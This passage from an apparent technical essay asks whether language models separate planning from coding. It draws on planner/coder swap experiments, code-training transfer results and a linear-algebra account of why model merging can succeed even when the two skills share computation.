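Wang and colleagues' experiment with separate planners and coders shows how far the two jobs can vary independently, though it doesn't measure anything inside a model. Each planner wrote three prose plans per problem, and every coder received the same plans. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' optional thinking mode so that less reasoning would happen outside the plan.

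The best evidence comes from two models of similar size. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved:

| | Qwen3-8B writes the code | Ministral-3-8B writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B writes the plan** | 26.29% | 28.95% |
| **Ministral-3-8B writes the plan** | 23.62% | 25.90% |

Qwen plans better than Ministral whichever model writes the code, but Ministral codes better whichever model writes the plan. Both rankings are the same on a second benchmark, Code2Bench. The differences are only about four or five of the 175 problems, but in 9 of 10 comparisons between groups of models, the same planner was best for every coder in the group. A model that plans better than another therefore doesn't necessarily code better.

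Of the 44 mixed pairs, 27 did at least as well as a single model, as one would expect if a plan's quality matters more than who wrote it. When both models followed GPT-5.6-Sol's plans, Qwen3.8-27B solved only about seven more LiveCodeBench problems than GPT-5.6-Sol (71.05% against 66.86%), and GPT-5.6-Sol did better on Code2Bench (41.17% against 38.40%). Plan quality made a much larger difference. Qwen3.8-27B solved 58.29% of the LiveCodeBench problems without a plan, but only 50.86% with plans from the weaker Qwen3.5-27B.

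None of this shows that a single model keeps the two functions in separate subspaces, because the plan passes between the models as text, which would look the same however the models were organized inside. The design could still help test for internal separation. An experimenter could ablate a candidate reasoning subspace in one model, have it write plans, and give these to an intact coder. The same damaged model could then write programs from an intact planner's plans. Repeating both steps with a candidate code subspace would measure the damage to finding a method separately from the damage to implementing it, which a single score on algorithmic problems can't do. The experiment would need problems that the coder fails without a plan, since it might otherwise find the method itself.

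### What transfer between skills can show

Training experiments can also test whether abilities are linked. Wang and colleagues trained three small models on a million examples of programming instructions and solutions. Both Qwen2.5-Coder models then solved a larger share of problems on Code2Bench and LiveCodeBench when they worked without a plan, and in 15 of 16 comparisons with fixed plans. The gains with fixed plans suggest that implementation itself improved. But Gemma-3-4B's score without a plan rose from 21.20% to 25.81% on Code2Bench and fell from 18.86% to 13.71% on LiveCodeBench. More training on code evidently doesn't improve every kind of programming, let alone reasoning in general.

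If training on code did improve a model's performance on logic puzzles in English, the improvement could have several explanations. The most obvious is that prose and code share reasoning machinery. However, programming data also contains comments and worked explanations in prose, which could train a separate mechanism for reasoning in prose. Training could also improve something more general, such as keeping track of names over a long text. Transfer in the other direction is ambiguous too, as with the steering vector fitted on mathematics that also improved programming. A lack of transfer would also be ambiguous, since a model might use the same machinery for both tasks but fail to apply a new skill outside the notation in which it learned it.

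Merging has a similar problem. Suppose training one copy of a model on code changes a weight matrix W by C, and training another copy on mathematics changes it by M. Adding both changes gives a merged model with the matrix W + C + M. For an input activation x from a programming task, the mathematical training adds Mx to the layer's output. If Mx is close to zero, the merged layer handles code almost as well as the same layer in the copy trained only on code.

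A successful merge does not show that mathematics and code use separate parts of the model. Suppose the mathematics change M has the simplest possible form, baᵀ, so that Mx = b(a·x). The vector a determines which inputs trigger the change, and b determines what it adds to the output. The interference vanishes whenever x is perpendicular to a, which could happen just because Python and mathematical notation produce different activations. The code change C could still write to the same direction b, and later layers could use that direction in the same way for both tasks. A merge can therefore succeed even if mathematics and code share all the computation after the layer. It can also fail when the functions are separate, for instance because the two changes together make some activations too large. Tracing where the two changes write, and ablating those directions during both tasks, would distinguish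 these cases better than the merged model's scores.
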